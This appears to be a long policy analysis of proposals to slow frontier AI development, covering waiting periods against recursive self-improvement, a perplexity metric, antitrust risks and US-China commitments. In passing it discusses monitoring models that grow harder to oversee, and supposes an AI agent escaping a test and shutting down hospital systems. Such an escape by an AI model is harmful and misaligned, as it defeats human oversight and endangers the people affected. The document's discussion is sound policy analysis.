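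The waiting period is the most original part. It is meant to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people taking part. It would make little difference at today's pace, but a big one if AI research sped up. Suppose the next model takes six months to build, and each new model halves the time needed to build the one after it. Ten generations would then arrive within 12 months. If a company had to wait three months after each one, they would take about 42 months, because the wait wouldn't shrink as the models improved.

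Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as writing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Developers often want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both but doubts that compulsory risk reports would achieve much. He can't see how to design one that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and says Anthropic itself already writes one safety document for California's law and another that it actually relies on.

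Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow a weaker version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research. In the example above, a 14-day wait would stretch the ten generations from 12 months to only about 17.

The harshest reading of these measures is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a programmer. He writes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the delayed training run or will see the new one, and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety research. He also found that Anthropic's October prospectus had listed the delay as a risk to revenue, a month before the company presented it as a demonstration of principle. This makes the delay look less like a response to recent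 events. But as the blogger accepts, the disclosure is also the best evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

He also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new models ten days after the first essay and ten days before the company's stock market listing. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a similar observation about OpenAI and Anthropic from The Washington Post. It's too early to conclude much from these releases, because companies train models well before releasing them. A slowdown that began in autumn 2026 would show up in the products of 2027.

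*People must remain in control of the future*, a memo from the same day by OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes two principles. The first is to set "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, which could rise as safety techniques improve. The second is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

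The memo doesn't specify a limit or who would enforce it, and it doesn't mention Amodei's waiting period. But Altman and Brockman do describe OpenAI's own experience of the enforcement problem. They write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", and it couldn't tell whether its rivals were being equally careful.

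Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". The same week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". Both statements appear in the column by VandeHei and Allen, and neither commits a company to anything.

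| Developer | Did or promised | Proposed | Only praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a training delay of at least six weeks, a 14-day wait | A law with compulsory tests, a 60- to 90-day wait and capability thresholds | US steps towards cooperation with China |
| OpenAI | Embedded evaluators, a pause in September, safety cases before large training runs, publishing a measure of its progress | Shared limits on superintelligence and safeguards at each threshold | Amodei's call for pacing |
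| Google DeepMind | Nothing new on pace | A standards body to test models before release | Amodei's direction and the British pact |
| Microsoft | Nothing new on pace | Regulation, without details | "Deliberate pacing" |
| xAI | Nothing new on pace | Competitors review each other's models | Amodei's first essay |

### A number to agree on

An agreement to slow down needs a way to measure the pace of AI development. Eight days before the memo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

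A model reads a text one token (a fragment of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model would have a lower perplexity, and one that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

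Pachocki thinks this number captures most of what matters, because a model gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and other techniques mostly harness that intelligence. If he is right, regulators could set a threshold and see a model approaching it during training, before anyone had built a product on it. OpenAI published its own figures even though competitors can use them to see where it stands. This small sacrifice is useful because rivals must now either do the same or visibly decline.

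The measure has weaknesses. Developers would have to test their models on the same text, which none of them could have trained on, and correct for differences in how they divide text into tokens. More seriously, two models with the same perplexity can be very unequal in practice, because one has had much more reinforcement learning or has better tools. A developer that is strong in those later stages could keep improving its models while staying within a perplexity limit. Altman and Brockman seem to accept this, since they want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but then the developers would have to agree on those evaluations as well.

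### Who would lose most from a slowdown?

David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, Jack Dorsey objected to preserving anyone's commercial advantage, and the investor Michael Burry also argued that pacing would protect the leaders. *National Review*, a conservative American magazine, said in an editorial quoted by The Week that it was "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation" and that the government might entrench Anthropic and OpenAI as something like public utilities. Vice-President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit like a trojan horse" when companies begged for regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*.

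The economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that the capture story does not fit a pause. Companies usually capture regulators to sell more or charge more, and a company that stops building better models gives its rivals time to catch up. This is a good argument about pauses, but Amodei isn't asking for one, and in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether slowing down protects the leader depends on the kind of rule.

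Suppose the leader is four months ahead of its closest rival, and each new generation of models takes six months to build.

| Rule | What happens to the lead | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone develops at half speed | The rival needs eight months, instead of four, to get where the leader is now | The leader |
| Nobody may pass a capability threshold | The rival catches up while the leader waits | The rival |
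| A company waits three months before building on a model, but only if that model advances the frontier | The rival overtakes in the second generation | The rival |

In the last row, the leader finishes its next two generations after 9 and 18 months. The rival doesn't have to wait, because its models aren't yet the most advanced, so it finishes the same two after 10 and 16 months.

The critics are therefore right about a uniform slowdown and probably wrong about the other two rules. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same wording would restrain Anthropic while it led. Thresholds would also stop the leader first, but a leader that also had the best safeguards could soon pass each one, while its rivals were still preparing their evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI might reasonably expect to be in that position, which is a better argument for the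 charge of regulatory capture than Sacks's argument about fixed costs.

Any long slowdown would hurt the two leaders financially, because they would still have to pay for the computing power they have ordered. OpenAI is probably the most exposed of the large developers, since its revenue has recently stopped growing.

Commercial interests predict some of the reactions well. Jensen Huang, who sells the chips, and Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is still trying to catch up, saw no need for a slowdown. Satya Nadella welcomed pacing but also supported open models and wide access to AI, which would bring customers to Microsoft's cloud.

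Musk's agreement with Amodei is surprising because xAI is also behind. He may believe what he says about the danger. Agreeing also required no sacrifice from him, and under his own proposal xAI would see its rivals' best models before the public did. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators is surprising too, because it meant accepting an outsider's rule when the company had more to hide than most that summer. After the Hugging Face attack, though, OpenAI needed someone else to vouch for its safety.

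Nearly everyone who supported pacing supported the version closest to an idea they already had. Hassabis mentioned his standards body, Musk his peer review, and OpenAI its own measure of progress. This adds a bargaining problem to the enforcement problem, and it helps explain why Amodei's second essay met what *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) calls a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

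A second group of critics thinks the leading developers are asking for too little. Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so a slowdown among American companies can't provide that much time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international deal. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

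Lifland and Amodei disagree about a factual question, which is how long researchers would need to learn to control superintelligence. A modest slowdown would be enough if they need a year or two, but not if they need ten. Clauses about auditors or thresholds will not settle that question.

Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei seemed to say yes in January, when he told an interviewer that he shared Hassabis's preference for a pause that all rivals would accept. He now calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. He may have meant a shorter pause in January, or he may have changed his mind. Better verification could make a pause possible if enforcement is the only obstacle. But if Amodei wouldn't want one even with perfect verification, the most that developers can agree on is a slower race.

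### Why antitrust law matters

American antitrust law prohibits rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to build AI more slowly looks a lot like such an agreement. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most other agreements case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

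A good motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete for work on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court replied that nobody can defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, since Congress has already decided in favour of competition. Developers who defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same argument.

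Companies can also use joint safety work to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

The table applies these rules to AI. The ratings are inferences, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| What developers might do | Legal risk | Reason |
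|---|---|---|
| Delay a model without consulting anyone | Low | There is no agreement |
| Share a jailbreak or an accident report | Low | Technical details reveal little about prices or plans |
| Agree on common safety tests | Moderate | A test can shut out competitors |
| Agree on release dates | High | Customers wait longer for a better product |
| Agree on a maximum speed or amount of computing | High | This limits what each company produces |
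| Jointly ask Congress to impose a limit | Low | Courts protect joint requests to the government |

Vance told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop. A developer can legally stop on its own, but its rivals would go on, and asking them to stop too would be legally risky.

The government has reassured companies about information sharing before. Companies had worried that telling each other about cyberattacks might look like collusion. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) answered in a joint statement that properly designed sharing was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, because details such as a virus's signature are technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. The next year, Congress added a formal exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

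A similar statement on AI would be easy to write for jailbreaks, accidents and dangerous capabilities, but it would help much less with pacing. The 2014 statement was reassuring because companies could share information about threats without discussing their business plans, which include when they will train their next models.

The Banks and Schiff exemption, now reportedly part of the annual defence bill, has the same limit because it covers only sharing data about threats. Even if it becomes law, it would not cover an agreement between two developers to postpone their models until March.

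Amodei and Altman are mostly talking about different things when they seem to disagree about whether the industry needs an exemption. Amodei wants the government to help arrange discussions and to provide limited exemptions for safety cooperation. Altman says that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence", by which he means measures such as independent auditors and safety cases, both of which a company can adopt alone. Altman's position is right for the first of Amodei's three steps and doubtful for the second. It also spares OpenAI from asking a hostile administration for a favour.

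Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged coordinated slowdown. They would have to prove an agreement, since the Supreme Court has held that similar behavior by competitors isn't enough by itself. Public posts in which rivals agree with each other could count against the defendants. But agreeing with Amodei in a post doesn't commit anyone to a date, and the delays so far differ in length and timing. OpenAI has also complained that it paused without knowing what its competitors were doing, which makes a conspiracy harder to prove.

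Cases like this limit the protection a friendly official can offer. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop state attorneys general from suing, or private plaintiffs, who can recover three times their losses. Developers would want a statute to protect an actual agreement on pace.

In 2020, the federal government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate on scarce equipment for the pandemic. Officials supervised the meetings, and companies that kept to the agreed plan had a defence against antitrust claims. AI developers could discuss training schedules in much the same way. This would require an administration that wanted a slower race, however, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

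Embedded evaluators could reduce the legal risk without any exemption. If each developer made its own public promise and an evaluator reported only whether the developer had kept it, rivals would learn enough to trust each other without exchanging their plans. An explicit agreement to make matching promises would still be legally risky.

### A limit set by Congress

Ya Libnan's reprint of the Axios column quotes Amodei as saying that the only way to ensure universal compliance is "to mandate it in law". A law would deal with both obstacles, because companies that obey the same legal limit aren't conspiring, and none of them has to trust the others to obey.

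An AI bill would have difficulty getting enough votes to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks such a bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, because Republican and Democratic voters feel much the same about AI. He cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. But overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

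Wiblin suggests starting with narrower measures that both parties already like. One would require developers to protect their model weights from theft by the Chinese government before they train more powerful models. Nobody would have to call this pacing, but it would work like one of Amodei's checkpoints, because a company with poor security would have to fix it before continuing. Zuckerberg would also find it harder to oppose than a coordinated slowdown, since Meta now has closed models worth stealing.

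## Can American and Chinese developers accept the same commitment?

Congress can set limits for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can't decide how fast DeepSeek or Alibaba train models in China. No court or regulator has power over all of these companies, so a commitment that covers both countries would have to suit both sides well enough that they kept it voluntarily. Chinese developers have already made several safety promises, mostly to a Chinese industry body.

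### What Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was at first the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments. It ranked just third among companies selling language models to Chinese businesses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, so three of the 20 signatories are Chinese (MLex, 2025). They accepted the same terms as the other signatories, including the promise to stop if a model is too dangerous. However, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

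Many of China's largest developers signed a domestic text instead. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, accepted safety commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance, which is part of a government research academy. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their computers, tell the public about their models' limits, and do safety research. A July 2025 version added international cooperation and more on the risks of frontier AI.

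The 2024 Chinese commitments are similar to the Seoul ones, and AI Frontiers describes them as a close mirror, but they lack the strictest duty. A company has to choose "realistic" risk baselines, but it doesn't promise to hold back a model that exceeds them. The promise to test models emphasizes reasoning and performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law. A company could keep that promise without checking whether its model helps people make pathogens, although it also promises to assess misuse in high-risk settings.

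The closest Chinese equivalent of an American safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their 2025 framework has "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" that give early warning, but it does not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

American developers have published more, but their frameworks are also incomplete. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks than before, but said these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

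Chinese companies' conduct has also changed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen of them have signed separate commitments on AI agents. Later issues cover a new safety department at ByteDance, curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. A staged release is particularly useful for an open model because the developer can look for problems before publishing the weights.

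### Chips, copying and open models

Developers in the two countries have three main commercial conflicts. The entries in this table are inferences from what each company sells.

| Measure | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | OpenAI and Anthropic; Huawei, which faces less competition in China | Nvidia; Chinese developers, especially Moonshot and Alibaba |
| A ban on unauthorized distillation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Chinese developers that rely on it, and their customers |
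| Limits on Chinese open models abroad | Closed American developers, and perhaps Mistral | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai; foreign customers who want cheap models |

American companies disagree about chip controls according to what they sell. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spent months lobbying for chip sales to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a second-tier chip, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped. Nvidia has since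 halted its H200 shipments to China.

Both companies appeal to the same national goal. Huang told Congress in December that "America must win the global AI competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026). He has long argued that America wins when developers everywhere, including in China, build on American chips.

China has a similar split. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few Nvidia H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Building that industry would help Huawei, but a Chinese developer that wants to train the best possible model this year would presumably prefer the Nvidia chips.

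Some Chinese developers have avoided the controls by renting chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. Some data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites someone familiar with Moonshot who estimated that losing all foreign computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, may be delayed until 2027. The rule could therefore slow Moonshot far more than Anthropic has offered to slow itself.

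The dispute over distillation is partly about the facts. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. In September, Anthropic made a similar accusation against several companies, including Z.ai and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

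Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Anthropic's count of exchanges, even if correct, doesn't show how much those exchanges improved anyone's model. Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out that the company distilled Claude and gained little from it. An independent inspector could compare Moonshot's training data with Anthropic's records, but neither company is likely to open its files for the other's benefit.

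*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and that China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Compromise is difficult because Chinese developers have little to gain from a mutual ban on copying models without permission, since Americans can already download many of the best Chinese models.

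Chinese developers also win users abroad by publishing their models' weights. A foreign company that wouldn't send its data to China can run DeepSeek's model on its own computers. Open weights also help a developer short of chips, because customers supply the computing power. American security analysts see this popularity as a threat. *Red Lines (2026)* counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models.

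### How much time does a lead buy?

Amodei limits his proposed slowdown among democracies to the size of their lead over China. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and continue at full speed, while American developers slow to half speed. The Chinese catch up after 16 months, during which the Americans make eight months' worth of progress and gain eight extra months for safety research. At three-quarters speed, the Americans would stay ahead for 32 months and make 24 months' worth of progress, which again leaves eight extra months. The extra time equals the initial lead, however much the Americans slow down.

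Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but he thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if they used up their whole lead, they would barely reach the bottom of his range. His plan therefore needs a longer lead or Chinese participation, but the chip controls that might lengthen the lead also make China less willing to take part.

If both countries slowed equally, the Americans would keep their lead in a safer race, just as the leading company would in a uniform slowdown at home. Chinese developers would remain second for as long as the agreement lasted, so they would probably prefer a shared capability threshold, which would let them catch up. American developers would like a threshold less for the same reason.

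President Trump has argued that slowing down would let China catch up, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument against a moratorium. An American slowdown would have that effect if it lasted long enough and China didn't join. Chinese critics object that common rules would lock in the American lead, and a uniform slowdown would do so.

A longer lead may not reassure Americans either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year while Americans kept describing China as catching up. Amodei has written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", a goal that sets no point at which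 the lead would be large enough to allow a slowdown.

### How China received the pacing essay

On 14 September, the state newspaper China Daily called the American executives' position a "coordinated play" to preserve their country's dominance. Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, said, "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the executives of fearmongering.

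TechRadar attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing, but The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, relaying The Washington Post, traces it to a column in the Global Times, another state newspaper. The column and the ministry's statement are both hostile, though only the ministry speaks for the government.

The Chinese government was also taking part of the danger seriously. On the day of the China Daily editorial, a standards body published a safety framework that described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement in AI. Its officials wrote that people should watch whether it might develop beyond human control, which is close to Amodei's worry.

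In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that several Chinese experts had rejected a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a government adviser who runs a state laboratory, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a state-linked research institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, but he also called for mandatory incident reports. None of these experts runs a company that competes with OpenAI.

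Chinese developers have said much less. NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that a DeepSeek engineer who worked on its V4.1 models rejected pacing because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He is one employee, and his company sells competing models, but his objection was about access and price, while the state newspapers' was about China's position in the world.

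Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.ai, have both spoken publicly about AGI and emphasized safety evaluation and responsible deployment. She wants the United States and China to cooperate, so she may slightly overstate the common ground. Neither man appears to have endorsed a slowdown. Chinese developers released 16 models in a month while Amodei was urging restraint, though they would have started work on most of these before his essay.

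### The incident channel

The two governments' first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

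Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks. At their September summit in Washington, they established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" while Beijing calls it AI.

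In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

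The channel itself has made less visible progress. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Its status was still unclear by early December, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen.

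The planned US-China channel for AI incidents would depend on developers, because governments can pass on only the incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on.

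If a Chinese developer's agent broke out of a test and shut down an American hospital's computers, the developer would have to notice, tell the Chinese government, and wait for officials there to warn the American government. Even if China copied the EU code's two-day limit for reporting damage to critical infrastructure, the warning might come two days too late to help the hospital. A late warning could still keep American officials from mistaking an accident for an attack.

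### What both sides could accept

Keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals is probably the easiest aim for American and Chinese developers to share. NDTV Profit, citing Forbes, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack as many as 100 organizations. The agents used DeepSeek and Kimi models and an older version of Claude, so companies in both countries have a reason to find out how he did it. They could agree to test whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks before releasing it.

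Deciding what to do after an open model fails such a test is harder. The Chinese government has generally supported open models, but it paid much more attention to their risks in its 2025 safety framework, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis. Chinese developers might accept delaying or withholding the few models that fail, as long as nobody uses the tests as an excuse to exclude the rest.

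Developers could also accept a duty to report escaped agents and serious cyber incidents to their own governments. They would need a common definition of an incident, which Gong has asked for, but wouldn't have to give rivals their weights or training data. The main difficulty is how the other government might respond to a report. A Chinese company that admitted its agent had entered an American network might expect sanctions, which would tempt it to keep quiet. The two governments could reduce this fear by agreeing not to punish a company merely for promptly reporting an accident.

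Sharing test methods looks feasible too. Bessent and Xiao both support it, and a developer can use another country's test without showing anyone the result. Companies would find it harder to agree to inspections. DeepSeek would see an embedded evaluator from Washington as a spy, and OpenAI would be unlikely to admit one from Beijing. Each country could use its own evaluators and exchange short findings, but each would then have to trust the other's evaluators.

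Gao's proposed restriction on systems that rewrite their own goals overlaps with what Amodei wants, which is to limit recursive self-improvement. Developers in both countries might accept a narrow rule that people must approve each new generation of models, since most would probably say they do this already. Enforcing anything stricter would be difficult. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the Hong Kong forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits, so even an honest developer could break the rule by accident.

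A shared limit on the speed of AI development is much less likely. China might accept one in exchange for more chips, but extra chips would shorten the American lead, and Congress is moving toward tighter restrictions on chips. The latest version of one bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or letting Chinese companies use them remotely.

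## Which commitments can hold when interests diverge?

Four questions help to explain why American and Chinese developers could share test methods more easily than a speed limit, and they work for any commitment among developers:

1. Who pays?
2. Who gains on rivals?
3. Can anyone see a breach?
4. Does a company that stays out profit?

Companies will have trouble agreeing on terms if a few of them bear most of the burden or if the rule changes who is ahead. Even after they sign, the agreement may fail if no one can detect breaches or if a company does better outside it.

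A few agreements need no enforcement because, as Torges explains in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, breaking one also hurts whoever breaks it. OpenAI gave the example of USB connectors, where a manufacturer that ignores the standard ends up with a product that fits almost nothing. A common format for incident reports might work this way. Most safety commitments don't, since a company that skips a safeguard usually saves money or time.

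The table applies the questions to four proposals. The answers are inferences from how developers earn money and from what outsiders can observe.

| Commitment | Who pays? | Who gains on rivals? | Can anyone see a breach? | Does a company that stays out profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | The company that reports | Companies that report little | Rarely, unless the accident is already public | Not much, if only members receive reports |
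| Outside audits | Every audited company, with small ones paying most relative to sales | Companies whose methods already suit the auditor | A missing audit is obvious, a shallow one less so | A little, but it may lose cautious customers |
| A fixed delay before using a new model to build the next | Mainly the leader, if the rule covers only models that advance the frontier | Its closest followers | Only from inside the company | A lot, and more as AI speeds up research |
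| Limits on open weights | Open developers, their customers and Nvidia | OpenAI and Anthropic | Almost always | A lot, because it attracts the users that others turn away |

Sharing incident reports takes little effort, but a company can easily pretend to take part while withholding its own. Suppose five companies each have ten near misses in a year. A company that reports none of its own still receives 40 reports from the others, and they can't tell it from a company that had no near misses. Expelling members that report little would also punish the careful ones. An evaluator with access to internal records could catch some of the cheating. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors all internal use of its frontier models with tools, so an evaluator could compare the alerts from that monitoring with what OpenAI reports to others.

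Outside audits have the best chance of lasting, because large developers can easily afford them and anyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor. Fixing what an auditor finds can cost far more than the audit. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring a new kind of monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required, so the same computers can do about 17 percent less training. A rival that never promised such monitoring could pass an audit of its own promises and use that computing for training.

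The temptation to break a fixed delay depends on how useful the new model is for research. A company that cheats gains

extra progress = length of the wait × (research speed with the new model − 1),

where a speed of 1 is what the company could manage with its older models. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a company that ignores a 90-day wait gains 45 days of progress. If it makes research three times as fast, the company gains 180 days. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the gains would be 7 and 28 days. So companies would be most tempted to cheat just when AI was improving itself fastest.

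Outsiders would also struggle to notice a breach. They can't even check OpenAI's published measure of progress, because the figures come from its internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report relaying TechCrunch. They can see even less when a company uses a new model privately. A long delay would probably need evaluators inside every leading company and penalties large enough to outweigh the gain from breaking it.

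A breach of limits on open weights would be obvious, because nobody can secretly offer a model to the whole world. But the companies that would lose most from these limits have no reason to sign, and one refusal could defeat the purpose. If four developers withhold the weights of models that can help make a biological weapon and a fifth publishes a model just as capable, an attacker uses the fifth, and the four have lost customers without making anyone much safer.

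### Ways to make agreement easier

The simplest way to win over a reluctant company is to ask for less. An agreement could restrict only those powerful open models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. That is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under such an agreement, Meta and Mistral could publish most of their models as before.

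Somebody still has to decide which models a narrower rule covers. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and admits that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment. A narrow rule also misses dangers that nobody thought to write down.

Compensation can help when a rule makes the group better off but hurts one member. Suppose that withholding an open model costs its developer $200 million and earns closed developers $500 million in extra sales. The closed developers could pay the open developer $300 million, and everyone in the deal would gain. But the open developer would have reason to exaggerate its loss, and each closed developer would prefer that the others pay. Such payments might also be illegal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a drug company can break antitrust law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper generic.

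A government could compensate open developers more safely by giving them computing power for research that doesn't require publishing dangerous models. This would make up for their loss and settle the disagreement over terms, but it wouldn't solve the enforcement problem, because a developer could still take the computing power and break its promise.

Developers can also agree on a rule before they know whom it will hurt. This is why a windfall clause is easiest to sign while nobody knows who will win. Torges was writing about how to stop AI systems built by different developers from fighting each other, but his reasoning also applies here. He expects developers who can't tell which arrangement favours them to care more about avoiding disaster than about getting the best deal. In late 2026, developers know roughly where they rank but not where they will rank in 2029. A rule that starts in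 2029 should therefore be easier to agree on than one that starts next month, though it might start too late.

Exempting small firms addresses the objection that only big companies can afford compliance. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding which companies have to prove that their systems are safe. Such exemptions work well for paperwork but badly for dangerous models, because a small company with little revenue could distill a frontier model into something nearly as capable. Basing the exemption on the model's capabilities rather than the company's revenue would avoid this, but the company would still have to test the model to know whether it was exempt. A short, cheap test for small companies might be a reasonable compromise.

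Independent review makes breaches easier to see if the reviewer can find problems and publish them. A company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. Anthropic has partly addressed this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the reviewers of its risk reports and request extra reviews. Reviewers may publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential information. This is better than letting management choose alone, but Anthropic wrote the rules and can change them. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't make it in a company's interest to keep a promise if the company gains more by breaking it than it loses when people find out.

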